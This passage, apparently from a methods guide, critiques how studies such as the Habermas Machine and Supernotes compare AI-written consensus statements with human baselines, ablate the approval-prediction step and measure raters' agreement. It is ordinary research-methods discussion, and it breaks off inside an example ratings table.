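Tessler and colleagues say they don't know whether their findings would generalise to other groups, but they see no reason to think the findings depend on anything distinctive about the UK. That is plausible for the basic task of combining written opinions, but less certain for the predictor, which learned from British participants discussing British policy in English. De and colleagues likewise trained their predictor only on notes in English. People in different countries also use rating scales differently, and "somewhat agree" may mean polite disagreement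 in one country and real support in another.

Researchers running a test in a new country should therefore recheck the predictor with local raters, on questions that divide people there, before relying on its choices. In Switzerland, for example, they would need enough German, French and Italian speakers to report the predictor's accuracy and the statements' approval separately for each language.

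## Comparing with statements written by people

A rating of 5 out of 7 for an AI-written statement is more informative if we know how the same people would have rated a statement written by a person. Researchers call the person's statement a human baseline. Some baselines are much easier to beat than others, and published tests have used very different ones.

| Human baseline, roughly from easiest to hardest | What the writers were trying to do | How often raters preferred the AI text |
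|---|---|---|
| Other participants' opinions | State their own view | 78% on average ratings, 65% best against best |
| Best note so far, on posts where no note had enough support | Add context to a misleading post | 75.2% |
| Statements by trained, paid amateurs | Write the statement the group prefers | 56% |
| Notes that two people drafted together | Agree on a text with a partner | No comparison with AI |
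| Statements by professional mediators | Find wording everyone accepts, with experience of doing so | No comparison in these studies |

The AI's lead shrinks as the baseline gets stronger, but the studies also used different topics, raters and rating questions, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The last three rows are ordered by judgment, because these studies did not test those baselines against one another.

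### Other participants' opinions

Bakker and colleagues compared statements from their 2022 model with opinions written by people in groups of four. They tested familiar topics with 189 people and unseen topics with 186. Each participant wrote an opinion, and the model produced three statements from the group's opinions. Participants then rated the three statements and the other three members' anonymous opinions.

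On familiar topics, participants' average rating was higher for the three statements than for the three opinions 78% of the time, and they rated their favourite statement above their favourite opinion 65% of the time. On unseen topics, the figures were 76% and 59.5%.

When a group is divided, AI statements can easily get a higher average rating than the members' own opinions. Suppose a group splits two against two, and one member rates their ally's opinion 6 and each opponent's opinion 2. The opinions average 3.3, so three AI statements rated 4 each would win. Comparing the member's favourite opinion with their favourite statement reverses the result, because the ally's opinion scores 6 and the best statement scores 4.

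The 65% is therefore the more informative figure, but it comes only from familiar topics. Bakker and colleagues describe the results on unseen topics as similar, which is true of the averages, but the figure for favourites falls from 65% to 59.5%. Judging by the published confidence intervals, that drop is about twice its standard error, so the AI's advantage may really be smaller on unseen topics.

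Even the comparison of favourites uses a weak baseline. The researchers describe the opinions as high-quality and often well reasoned, but acknowledge that people did not write them with consensus in mind. The AI had also read the opinions of the people who would rate its statements, while the human writers had read only their own. One participant in the speed-limit example wrote about the limits "in our area", which would be hard for a reader from another town to agree or disagree with. The AI statement in that example was also longer, at 63 words, compared with 43, 48 and 32 for the opinions.

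Letting each person choose a favourite probably favoured the opinions in this comparison, though, because four people can choose four different opinions when a group looking for common ground needs one text. A tester could instead take the single opinion that the other three members liked best on average and compare it with one AI statement, fixed in advance, using the same three people's ratings. The AI would probably win by more. This would show whether a group does better with an AI statement than by adopting one member's view. Groups do face that choice, but the comparison wouldn't test whether people can write consensus statements.

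### Existing notes on X

In the Supernotes experiment, De and colleagues showed each of 42 participants 12 posts from a pool of 100. For each post, participants saw the supernote and the best existing note in random order, without knowing which was which. They preferred the supernote 75.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 71% to 79%). Supernotes averaged 0.76 on the Community Notes scale from 0 to 1, and existing notes averaged 0.58. Even when participants rated both notes "helpful", they chose the supernote 68.9% of the time.

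The existing notes came only from posts where no note had yet gained enough support, and the researchers excluded notes that already had enough negative ratings to count as unhelpful. They therefore never compared the supernotes with a note that raters with different viewpoints had already accepted.

This choice suits the intended use, because a supernote adds little to a post that already has a successful note, and De and colleagues report that 91% of posts with proposed notes never get a successful one. But the 75.2% is evidence that supernotes improve on unsuccessful notes, not that they beat the best notes people write.

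The choice of posts also helped the AI, because the researchers used only those where their own predictor favoured the supernote. If this rule excluded half of all eligible posts, and participants would have preferred the supernote on only 45% of the excluded posts, the preference across all eligible posts would be about 60%. In addition, the "best" existing note was the one with the highest score from early ratings, and a note with few ratings can easily rank above a better one.

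A published example shows where some of the supernotes' advantage comes from. A post claimed that President Biden would cancel medical debt if re-elected. One user's note pointed out that Biden lacked the authority and linked to an article about a Supreme Court ruling. Another made a similar point but gave "Commonsense.com" as its source. A third reported that his administration planned to ban medical debt from credit reports. The supernote combined the first and third notes, with both links, in 35 words, while the original notes had between 10 and 27.

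Participants saw the largest advantages for supernotes in important context and high-quality sources, as we would expect from a text that merges several people's research. The improvement is real, but part of it comes from the people who found the material. A harder baseline would be a person merging the same notes within the same 280-character limit.

### The Habermas Machine against amateur mediators

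Tessler and colleagues gave their human writers the same goal as the AI. They recruited 439 people in 75 six-person groups and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. They trained the mediators to write effective group statements and offered them a bonus for each statement the group preferred, worth up to roughly half of their base pay.

Each group discussed four questions. For each question, the five members other than the mediator wrote their opinions, then compared a statement from the mediator with one from the Habermas Machine. There was no critique phase, so they compared only initial statements. Participants preferred the AI's statement in 56% of comparisons and the mediator's in the rest. In a statistical model that allowed for repeated judgments, the AI's chance of being preferred was 57.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 53.5% to 61.4%.

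This lead is clear but modest. If five people each independently had a 56% chance of preferring the AI statement, a majority would still prefer the human mediator's statement in 39% of groups.

Participants also endorsed the AI statements more strongly (odds ratio 1.36) and rated their quality higher (1.54). Suppose a typical participant has a 60% chance of giving the mediator's statement "agree" or better, which is odds of 1.5. Multiplying by 1.36 gives odds of 2.04 for the AI's statement, or a 67% chance.

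The AI statements were about a fifth longer, averaging 125.9 words against 105 for the mediators'. The researchers had expected this and, in pilot tests, tried several ways of encouraging mediators to write more. They found that length affected the rankings and the ratings of endorsement and quality. The AI statements still received higher endorsement ratings when the researchers controlled for length.

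The main article makes this claim only for endorsement. The 56% comes from rankings, so length may explain part of it. Statistical control is also imperfect. It corrects for readers who simply take length as a sign of care, but it can also remove credit that a statement deserves when it is longer because it includes another person's concern. A shared length limit, such as 100 to 120 words, would avoid much of this difficulty.

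Tessler and colleagues call the mediators nonprofessional. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes them as untrained, which conflicts with the original article. The mediators had instructions and a reason to try, but they came from the same pool as the other participants, and nobody had selected them for skill. A later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, leaves out this qualification when it summarises the result as AI "outperforming human mediation".

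An average over 75 randomly chosen people can also obscure some very good writers. Suppose mediators' true win rates follow a bell curve centered on 44%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. About 27% of mediators would then beat the AI more often than not, and the best tenth would win about 62% of the time on average. The experiment could not identify them because each mediator received at most 20 votes, which leaves a margin of error of at least 22 points. A tester could find them by holding a qualifying round, then testing the strongest writers on new questions.

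The overall figure also doesn't show which side of a dispute preferred the AI. If minorities made up 29% of the group, as in the main Habermas Machine experiments, the AI could win 56% overall with 60% support from the majority and only 46% from the minority, who would then prefer the human mediator.

### The outside judges

Tessler and colleagues had about five outside judges rate each statement on nine qualities. The 155 judges had contributed no opinions to the discussion. They rated the AI statements as clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's perspective and less likely to express the writer's own opinion than the statements written by people. Their ratings showed no statistically significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority view or were polarising.

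The result for clarity and informativeness is the strongest (p = 0.001). The others have p-values between 0.02 and 0.04. If nine independent qualities were tested and none really differed, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 37%. Unless the published values are already corrected, a strict correction for nine tests would lower the threshold to about 0.006, and only the clarity result would pass.

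The ratings that showed no clear difference matter more for common ground, because a statement can be clear and informative while leaving out dissenters' views. Tessler and colleagues report in their one-page summary that outside judges rated the AI statements higher for perceived fairness. The detailed results support this only indirectly, through the finding about the writer's own opinion. When asked directly whether a statement was a fair summary, the judges did not clearly favour either kind.

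The study may still have missed a real difference in how well the AI's statements and people's statements represented the minority. Standard errors in this part of the study were mostly around 0.11, so a regression coefficient had to exceed about 0.22 to count as significant. The AI's advantage in capturing the majority view was 0.225, just above that threshold, and an equally large difference in representing the minority, in either direction, could easily have fallen below it.

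Outside judges can only assess whether a statement seems fair, so finding out whether the minority accepts it requires asking members of the minority.

### Notes that people draft together

Two people who disagree can ask each other how they would react to a statement, while a lone mediator has to guess. In *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation*, Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) tested whether joint drafting improves notes on misleading political posts. They recruited 432 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2023. Each person wrote a note alone, then discussed the post with a partner in an online chat, and the pair revised the note together. Some pairs were from the same party and others were mixed.

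Three expert raters gave the individual notes an average helpfulness score of 2.9 out of 10 and the joint notes 3.4. The researchers also recruited 1,610 raters, half from each party, who had not written any notes. These raters saw a smaller improvement, which was statistically significant among Republicans but not among Democrats.

When the chat hid the partners' party affiliations, Democratic raters scored joint notes 0.45 points higher than the average of the two individual notes, and Republican raters scored them 0.54 points higher. These gains disappeared when the chat showed the affiliations. A tester who wants a strong human baseline should therefore have political opponents write together without showing them each other's party.

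Everyone wrote alone first, so the joint notes also benefited from a second attempt and more time to think. Juncosa and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the whole improvement to collaboration. A control group that revised its notes alone would separate the two effects. Whatever the cause, people can write better notes than their first solo attempts, so comparing AI with those attempts underestimates how well people can write.

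The study did not include AI-written notes, so it is unclear whether joint drafts would do as well as supernotes. The gains from joint drafting were about half a point on a ten-point scale, or 5% of the scale, while the gap between supernotes and existing notes was 18% of its scale. This comparison is rough because the posts, raters and writers were all different, but it suggests that joint drafting alone might not close the gap.

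### Conditions for a fair comparison

In a fair comparison, the AI and the human writer have the same aim and information, have enough time, and produce a similar number of drafts of similar length. Raters should see the texts in random order and know the same amount about who wrote each one. None of the three comparisons with AI clearly meets all of these conditions.

| Condition | Participants' opinions | Existing notes | Amateur mediators |
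|---|---|---|---|
| Same aim | No | Partly: both add context, but only the AI had to merge notes | Yes |
| Same information | No: only the AI read the group's opinions | No: the AI could draw on several people's notes | Mostly: both worked from the group's opinions |
| Time for people | Five minutes | Up to each volunteer | Several minutes |
| Length | AI longer in the published example | Same limit, but AI longer in the published example | AI longer, with a statistical adjustment |
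| Drafts | 16 for each AI statement, one for each person | 100 AI candidates, a few human notes | 16 AI candidates, one submitted statement |
| Random order | Yes | Yes | Not stated in the main article |
| Authorship | No names, but the style is a strong clue | Hidden | Not stated in the main article |

The mediator contest comes closest to giving human writers the same aim and information as the AI, but the match is not complete. The Habermas Machine had learned from the ratings of 2,473 earlier participants, while the mediators had only their training as mediators. Testers could narrow this gap by showing human writers a few dozen past statements with their ratings.

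The AI and the human mediators also need the same freedom to introduce ideas. *Habermas Machine* includes a session on compulsory voting in which the AI proposed that the government encourage turnout without coercion, an option no participant had mentioned. A human mediator who thinks the task is to summarise might not feel free to add such an option. The instructions should state whether mediators may propose new compromises.

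The AI writes a statement in seconds, which no human could match, so a fair comparison should test whether human mediators would write better statements with more time. A tester could randomly assign half of the mediators five minutes and the other half thirty. If the second group beats the AI more often, the AI's lead in the five-minute contest is partly a result of the deadline.

The number of drafts may matter more. In the earlier selection example, choosing the best of 16 candidates gained 0.53 points. If human statements varied as much, choosing the best of three would gain 0.25. An organiser could ask several people to write statements, then ask another person who has read the group's opinions to choose one.

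Whether the AI and the human mediator should have the same number of drafts depends on the claim being tested. Producing drafts cheaply is an advantage of AI, and an organiser choosing between an AI system and one mediator may reasonably let the system write many drafts. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed, fairness and scale than on "superhuman" mediation. But comparing 16 AI drafts with one human draft is not a fair test of the claim that AI writes better consensus statements than people do. Ideally, the report should also include the cost of each method, so that readers can see what the same budget would buy.

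Human writers may secretly use AI. Tessler and colleagues collected their data between January and August 2023, after ChatGPT had become public, and their mediators had a financial reason to submit the best text they could. Juncosa and colleagues consider AI use unlikely in their experiment because such tools were not yet widely accessible, but ChatGPT had been available for more than half a year by then. If some "human" statements came from a chatbot, the tester would partly be comparing one AI with another. A tester could add a separate group that openly uses AI, since many mediators would now work that way.

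### Hidden and disclosed authors

In the main Habermas Machine experiments, participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements. Tessler and colleagues do not say in the main article whether participants in the mediator contest knew which statement came from the human. If participants did know, the 56% could partly reflect what they think of AI.

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, asks in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) whether people would judge identical statements differently if they thought one came from an AI and the other from a human mediator. They might consider the AI more neutral and examine its text less critically, but they might also be less willing to endorse an offer from a machine. MINT Lab's *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes* (2025) summarises a letter to *Science* in which Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg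 express a related concern, that perceived objectivity influenced how participants evaluated the AI-mediated process. Neither criticism includes a measurement of the effect, so even its direction is uncertain.

A tester can measure the effect of authorship labels without deceiving anyone. A randomly chosen half of the raters see the two statements without labels, and the other half see them with truthful labels. If 54% prefer the AI statement when the author is hidden and 60% prefer it when the author is known, the labels account for 6 percentage points. The unlabelled comparison is the better test of the writing, but the labelled one is a better forecast for an organiser who plans to tell participants that the text is AI-written.

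Removing names may not hide the author. In the comparison with participants' opinions, for example, a text that began "We believe" appeared beside texts about one person's neighbourhood. Testers should therefore ask raters, after they have finished, to guess which statements an AI wrote. If raters choosing between two texts are right about half the time, the blinding worked, but if they are right 80% of the time, the tester has to treat the comparison as partly labelled.

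### Testing against professionals

In 2022, Bakker and colleagues considered using expert consensus-writers as a source of training examples. They pointed out that a model trained to imitate human examples may also learn to copy the poor ones. Experts would be more useful for writing statements to compare with the model's, because these would show how much the model could still improve.

The simplest contest would repeat the amateur one with professional mediators, giving them the same written opinions, the same word limit and enough time to revise. But this would leave out much of a mediator's work, such as meeting each side privately to ask which objections are essential and which are negotiable. A paragraph written in five minutes often doesn't contain that information. A second contest should let the mediators question participants before writing and let the AI system use its critique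 phase, with both taking the same total amount of participants' time.

The number of professionals matters as well as the number of votes. If their true win rates against the AI vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average for five professionals has a standard error of 4.5 points, however many statements each one writes. With 25 professionals, the standard error falls to 2 points. A contest against a few well-known mediators would mostly measure how good those particular people are, although it would attract more attention.

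## Measuring what the prediction step adds

The AI's lead over human writers could come from fluent writing alone, because replacing a person with an AI system both changes the writing and adds the selection step. To measure what the predictions contribute, a tester has to keep the writing model and the opinions the same, remove only the selection step, and have people rate the statements from both versions.

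### The DeepMind ablation

Bakker and colleagues included this comparison in their main evaluation. Each group rated two statements from each of four versions of the system. The full version chose the candidate with the highest predicted mean agreement out of 16. Another used the same writing model, with the same extra training, but drew a single sample and made no predictions. The other two used the original language model, Chinchilla, without extra training. One prompted it with three example statements and the other with none.

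The researchers analysed the ratings with an ordinal regression, which estimates how far each version moves people up the agreement scale while accounting for differences between participants and between questions.

| Comparison | Familiar topics: coefficient (standard error) | Unseen topics: coefficient (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Selection against no selection, same writer | 0.12 (0.047), p = 0.011 | 0.26 (0.071), p = 0.0002 |
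| Trained writer without selection against prompting with examples | 0.40 (0.055) | 0.35 (0.071) |
| Prompting with examples against prompting without | 0.05 (0.06), no clear difference | 0.17 (0.089), no clear difference |

A coefficient of 0.12 multiplies the odds of a rating at or above any given point on the scale by about 1.13. If 60% of people would give an unselected statement "agree" or better, about 63% would give it to a selected one. With a coefficient of 0.26, about 66% would. On familiar topics, selection accounts for 0.12 of the full system's 0.52 lead over prompting with examples, or a little under a quarter, and training the writer accounts for the rest.

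The effect of selection looks about twice as large on unseen topics (0.26 versus 0.12), but the difference is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

Win rates show a similar pattern. In a separate experiment with 224 people, the full system beat prompting with examples 79.9% of the time (95% confidence interval 73.9% to 85.6%) and prompting without examples 82.0% of the time (76.6% to 87.5%). It beat a smaller version of itself, with 1.4 billion parameters, only 59.4% of the time, and Bakker and colleagues describe its lead over the same writer without selection as similar. The win rates of around 80% therefore mostly reflect the effect of training the writer rather than of predicting approval.

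The results look better for selection on divisive questions, where at least one member of the group started on the other side. The researchers counted the statements that divided the group less than the original position statement did, and the rounds in which at least one of a version's two statements won every member's agreement.

| Version | Statements less divisive than the position statement | Rounds in which some statement won everyone's agreement |
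|---|---|---|
| Trained writer with selection | 65.6% (61.9% to 69.3%) | 40.8% (35.4% to 46.2%) |
| Trained writer without selection | 58.8% (54.9% to 62.6%) | 31.9% (26.8% to 36.9%) |
| Prompting with examples | 53.1% (49.4% to 57.2%) | 31.6% (26.4% to 36.6%) |
| Prompting without examples | 54.6% (50.8% to 58.4%) | 33.8% (28.7% to 39.2%) |

The difference between 40.8% and 31.9% is probably real, even though their intervals overlap slightly. The difference is 8.9 points, with an interval from about 1.5 to 16.3 if we treat the two figures as independent. The same groups rated both versions, so a paired analysis would probably be more precise.

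Training the writer raised average agreement a lot, but without selection the trained writer did no better on unanimity than plain prompting. Only selection raised unanimity, which is the best evidence in the study that predicting approval helps to find common ground. One possible reason for the difference is that better writing turns "agree" into "strongly agree" among people who are already content, while selection removes statements that somebody would reject.

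The 40.8% overstates how often a group would get a unanimous result in practice, because each version had two chances per round and an organiser would normally put forward only one statement. If the two chances were independent, a single statement would succeed about 23% of the time with selection and 17% without it.

Selection can increase agreement by passing over a compromise. In the smoking example, the selected statement opposed a ban in the home and averaged 5.5 out of 7. The same writer's unselected statement proposed a ban only where children are present and averaged 4, with two members neutral, one agreeing and one disagreeing. Even the member who wanted a full ban rated this compromise lower than the statement that opposed any ban. The selected statement's lowest rating was also higher.

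### What the ablation leaves open

The full system's statements also received more "excellent quality" ratings, and Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that these statements may be more sensible or better written in general. The predictor may therefore work partly by removing clumsy drafts, which would help any group equally. The experiment in which the researchers left out some members' opinions doesn't rule this out, because the writing model also received the remaining opinions and could have tailored the statements to them without the predictor.

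A tester could check whether the predictor is recognising good writing or predicting what a particular group will like by running the selection step twice on the same 16 candidates, once with the group's own opinions and once with another group's opinions on the same question. The predictor is recognising good writing if the group likes both winners equally, but if people prefer the winner chosen with their own opinions, it is predicting something about them. A simpler control would be to choose the longest candidate.

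The ablation may also understate what the predictions contributed, because they influenced the writing model's training. In the second round, 2,355 of its 3,880 training examples (61%) were highly rated candidates that the first predictor had picked. Removing the selection step at the end doesn't undo that influence. A cleaner test would train a second writing model on an equal number of unselected candidates.

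### Choosing for the mean, the product or the minimum

If the selection step works as intended, changing its goal should change the result. Bakker and colleagues tested this with people by having the same system choose candidate statements by the highest predicted mean, product or minimum of the group's ratings. One low rating affects the product more than the mean but less than the minimum. They then calculated the mean, product and minimum of the group's real ratings for each choice. The statement chosen for the highest predicted minimum should have had the highest real minimum, and likewise for the mean and product.

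None of the three rules had the expected advantage. Choosing statements by their predicted mean approval even produced a higher actual minimum than choosing them by their predicted minimum.

The researchers think the rules favour much the same statements. They point out that their main system, which used the mean, also beat all three weaker versions on the group's lowest rating. That is fair evidence that choosing by the mean doesn't sacrifice dissenters, but another rule might still help them more.

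Another possible explanation, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that the predictions or the pool of candidates may have led both rules to select the same statement. Suppose a group of five would rate statement X at 6, 6, 6, 6 and 2, and statement Y at 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4. X has the higher mean (5.2 against 4.8) and Y the higher minimum (4 against 2), so the two rules should select different statements. But if the predictor underestimates the fifth person's dislike of X, and forecasts that they will rate X at 5 and Y at 4.5, X wins under both rules.

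The candidate pool could cause the same result even if the predictor were perfect. One model writes all 16 candidates from the same set of opinions. If all 16 oppose a smoking ban, no selection rule can choose a statement that the ban's supporters would accept.

If the researchers' explanation is right, an organiser can use the mean without worrying about the choice of rule. If the predictor or the pool is at fault, that choice could matter a great deal once someone improves them.

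The tester can count how often the three rules choose the same candidate without using any raters. If two rules agree in 60% of 200 rounds, only the other 80 rounds can show a difference between them, and the margin of error on a win rate is about 11 points either way. A null result would then be weak evidence that the two rules perform equally well.

A better check is to have people rate all 16 candidates for some questions, then apply each rule to the real ratings. The 2022 study allowed about a minute per candidate, so this would take a group roughly a quarter of an hour per question. If the rules still choose the same statement, the researchers' explanation is right. If the rules choose different statements with real ratings but not with predicted ones, the predictor is the problem. If every candidate gets a low rating from at least one person, the writer never produced a statement that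 everyone could accept.

Without such a check, nobody should claim that a system protects minorities because it maximises the predicted minimum.

### Supernotes without the scoring step

De and colleagues ran their ablation as a follow-up experiment. Twenty participants each saw 20 posts from a set of 40. For every post they chose between the supernote and a summary drawn at random from the AI's candidates, without knowing which was which. They preferred the supernote 61.5% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 66%).

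That interval is about what 400 independent choices would give, but each person made 20 of the choices and each post received 10. If choices by the same person had a correlation of 0.05 and choices about the same post a correlation of 0.1, the interval would widen to roughly 53% to 70%, which would still show an advantage but leave its size much less certain. A regression that accounted for participants and posts also found a clear preference for supernotes.

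The result measures the effect of the whole scoring component, so it can't show how much predicting approval adds by itself. The component also removes candidates that contain opinion, speculation or invalid links, and about 8% of candidates failed the link check alone. If the random summaries skipped these filters, some of them would have been faulty. If 10% were faulty and lost nine times out of ten, the supernote's win rate against the sound ones would be about 58%, and the filters would account for around three points of the result. A fair ablation would draw the random summary from the candidates that pass every filter.

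Selection also affects which facts appear in the note. Each candidate merges a different subset of the notes that users proposed, so a supernote can win because it draws on better source notes. When both texts used the same source notes, participants preferred the supernote 59.1% of the time (interval 50% to 68%). Judging from the percentages, only about 110 of the 400 choices were of this kind. When the source notes differed, the figure was 62.4% (57% to 68%). The evidence that the predictor can choose the better wording of the same facts is therefore suggestive at most.

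The two Supernotes experiments also allow a rough estimate of how well an unselected AI summary would do against the best existing human note. The supernote's odds of winning were 3.03 against the human note (75.2% to 24.8%) and 1.60 against the random summary (61.5% to 38.5%). If these odds combine by simple multiplication, as a common model of paired comparisons assumes, the random summary's odds against the human note are

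$$\frac{3.03}{1.60}\approx1.90$$

which is a win rate of about 65%. De and colleagues did not run that comparison, and the two experiments used different participants, so this is only an estimate. But it suggests that more than half of the advantage over human notes would remain if the system published a random candidate.

### The Habermas Machine and Gemini 1.5 Pro

Tessler and colleagues collected data from 1,692 people in 349 groups for ablations of both the predictor and the writer's extra training. The main article mentions these ablations but gives no effect sizes, so its headline results can't show how much either component contributed.

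The forum explainer *Habermas Machine* describes a session on compulsory voting, from the supplementary material, in which a group compared the trained writer and the original model, each with and without the simulated election. The trained writer with the simulated election won the first vote, and the trained writer without it won after the critiques. One session can't show which version is better in general, but the design is good because it can show whether the simulated election helps a weak writer more than a strong one.

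Tessler and colleagues also compared their system with a prompted version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer Google model, and report evidence that their smaller trained model did better. According to the explainer, this comparison tested how well the models predicted people's rankings of existing statements, not how well they wrote new ones. The researchers ranked statements by the probability Gemini assigned to their wording, and also asked Gemini for a ranking directly. Both methods beat chance, but both did significantly worse than the 1.4-billion-parameter predictor.

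The explainer's author thinks the first method is a strange stand-in for testing Gemini as a writer. A model can write an excellent statement and still be poor at guessing how five particular people would rank four other statements. The comparison is a reason to train a predictor on real ratings instead of prompting a general model, at least with the models of 2024. It provides almost no evidence about how people would have rated a statement that Gemini wrote.

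### Newer models

All of these results come from older models. Chinchilla dates from 2022, and De and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The prompted Chinchilla was an especially weak baseline because it had not been trained to follow instructions, so the task had to be presented as a document about a citizens' jury for the model to continue. In one published example, four of five participants supported house-price subsidies, at least under some conditions, but the prompted model's entire statement was a flat rejection of them.

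A better writing model could make selection less useful. In the earlier example with 16 candidates, whose true ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, selection gained 0.27 points. If a newer model writes candidates that are better but more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.15, selection with the same predictor gains only 0.08 points. A newer model may also predict who would object as it writes, without a separate step. But newer models might also make better predictions, which would make selection more useful, and only a new test can show which effect is larger.

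Some recent papers compare newer or smaller models, but with automated scoring instead of people's ratings. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), for instance, used a text classifier to check whether each consensus statement took the same side as the majority. It reports that 56.2% of the Habermas Machine's statements did not. The figures for three small off-the-shelf models were 56.0% for GPT-4.1 Nano, 59.9% for Apertus 8B and 63.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. On this measure, the Habermas Machine had no advantage over the best of them. But a statement that departs from the majority position may be a successful compromise or a bad summary, and the classifier doesn't distinguish between them.

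*Habermolt* (2026) comes closer to the right comparison. It describes a system in which AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. For ten deliberations, the researchers gave the same opinions to several selection methods and a single-draft baseline, and used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, to write the new statements. Two other language models then judged which statement better represented each agent.

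The judges saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted only agents for whom a judge gave the same verdict twice. This is a sensible way to guard against judges that favour whichever text comes first, but it can make a small advantage look large. If a judge is consistent for 40 of 100 agents and picks the selected statement for 28 of those, the reported win rate is 70%, even though the judge's verdict changed with the order for the other 60. A report should give the share of inconsistent verdicts next to the win rate.

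Blair and Larson also tried a prompt-only version of the Habermas Machine that used Llama 3.1 8B. It averaged 9.67 on their perplexity measure, worse than the best of four ordinary samples, but they had chosen that sample using the same measure.

### A four-arm test

The smallest experiment that separates these effects has four arms, and each group rates one statement from each.

| Arm | How the tester produces the statement |
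|---|---|
| Human text | A person writes it with the same opinions, aim and length limit |
| One AI draft | The model reads all the opinions and writes the best consensus statement it can, once |
| Random candidate | The tester draws one candidate at random from the pool, after any filters and before any scoring |
| Selected candidate | The system picks the candidate from the same pool with the highest predicted approval |

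The effect of the selection step is the gap between the selected candidate and the random one. Comparing the single draft with the human text shows what AI writing achieves without selection.

It is useful to include both a single draft and a random candidate because they can differ a lot. Developers vary the pool of candidates to help selection, either by making the model's word choices more random or by showing it only some of the material, as De and colleagues did with the source notes. This can make the average candidate worse than a single draft written with all the material and ordinary settings. A system could then easily beat its own random candidates and still do no better than the single draft. The 61.5% result for Supernotes has this problem, because the random summary may have used only some of the available notes.

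All three AI arms need the same model, the same information and the same limits on length and content. The random draw should include the eventual winner, because excluding it would make the pool look slightly worse than it is. With 16 candidates, the draw will pick the winner about once in 16 rounds, and those rounds count as ties.

Testers can add an inexpensive arm alongside the human one, in which the predictor chooses among the contributors' own opinions. In the house-price example, the 2022 system's selected statement repeated most of one participant's paragraph word for word, including "I wouldn't want this to be seen as a handout". If a group likes such a statement, the credit belongs to the participant who wrote the paragraph and perhaps to the predictor, but hardly to the AI writer.

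The number of rounds depends mainly on how small a benefit from selection the tester wants to detect. Suppose the difference between two statements' average ratings has a standard deviation of one point from round to round. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.27 points at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs about

$$\left(\frac{2.8}{0.27}\right)^2\approx108$$

rounds. If a newer model's candidates are so alike that the gain is 0.08 points, it needs about 1,200. A trial with 50 groups and one question each would probably miss both.

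An organiser can use separate figures for each side of the divide to decide whether the predictor is worth having. If the selected candidate beats the random one but only ties with the single draft, the predictor works but the organiser doesn't need it, because asking a good model once would produce a statement people like just as much.

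## Asking for approval and analysing the answers

A statement can look popular or unpopular with the same raters, depending on what the tester asks them and how their answers are scored.

### Five questions about one statement

In the smoking example, the member who wanted a ban "somewhat disagreed" with a statement that opposed one. That member could still have thought the statement well written and a fair summary of the group's opinions, preferred it to a vaguer alternative, and accepted it as the group's position because the other three members opposed a ban.

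| Judgment | A question that asks for it | What a favourable answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Do you personally agree with this statement? | Whether it reflects what others in the group wrote |
| Writing quality | Whatever your own view, how clear and well argued is it? | Whether anyone agrees with it |
| Fairness | How fairly does it summarise these opinions? | Whether the rater shares any of them |
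| Preference | Which of these two statements do you prefer? | Whether the rater likes either of them |
| Acceptance | Could you accept this as your group's position, even if you would have put it differently? | Whether it matches the rater's own view |

Bakker and colleagues asked about agreement and quality on separate seven-point scales, and told participants to judge the writing regardless of how much they agreed. But they also told participants that a high-quality statement should justify its position. Someone who rejects the position will often find the justification weak too, so disagreement could lower the quality rating as well as the agreement rating.

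The researchers worry that participants may use their agreement rating as a stand-in for their quality rating, or the reverse. If readers tend to agree with whatever sounds well argued, group members who write with confidence or authority could gain more influence over the statement. In the experiment with left-out opinions, leaving people out lowered their agreement much more than their quality ratings, so participants were not simply giving the same answer twice. The two ratings could still influence each other, though. A tester could check by asking some raters only about agreement and others only about quality. If average agreement is the same whether or not people also rate quality, the quality question probably isn't affecting their agreement.

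The exact wording of the question may matter less than the table suggests. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 7,434 people in the United States rated chatbot responses to questions on 20 divisive issues. They said whether they approved of a response, and whether it was fair, was biased, summarised the issue well and included their own view. Answers to the five questions correlated strongly.

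However, answers to two questions can correlate perfectly and still show different levels of approval. If everyone rates a statement's fairness one point above their agreement with it, the correlation is 1, but far more people may rate it favourably for fairness than for agreement. None of the five questions was about whether participants agreed with the position a response took. The responses that most often won high and equal approval from both sides had a short paragraph for each side. People can approve of such a text while rejecting half of it, so Stray and colleagues found agreement about what makes a good answer among people who still disagreed about the policy.

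Acceptance is the hardest of the five judgments to isolate. Tessler and colleagues asked Habermas Machine participants whether they personally agreed with each statement. The researchers acknowledge that people may have endorsed a statement because it seemed the outcome of a fair process, without fully sharing its view. At the end of each round, participants also chose the text that best expressed their current perspective. They picked the final group statement in 66.6% of cases and their own original opinion in 33.3%. Some of those who picked their own opinion may have been happy for the group to adopt the statement. Their answers don't show how many, but asking about agreement and acceptance separately would.

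Satisfaction with the process is another separate measure. The survey for *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) asked participants how satisfied they were with each way of writing a policy, and separately whether the AI agent that spoke for them had represented their opinions accurately. Someone who enjoyed the discussion might rate the process highly and still think the agent got their view wrong.

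Testers may also want to know whether a statement is useful. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measures how suitable a summary is for making decisions, as well as how well it represents opinions and how informative and neutral it is. *Habermolt* describes a five-point scale for practical content, from a pure principle at 1 to a drafted policy at 5. Its judges were language models, but people could use the same scale. "Road safety is important" would score 1, so testers would know that its high approval was only for a general principle.

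### Turning ratings into a result

Suppose five people rate their agreement with an AI-written statement and a human-written one on the seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral, 5 is "somewhat agree" and 6 is "agree".

| Rater | AI statement | Human statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
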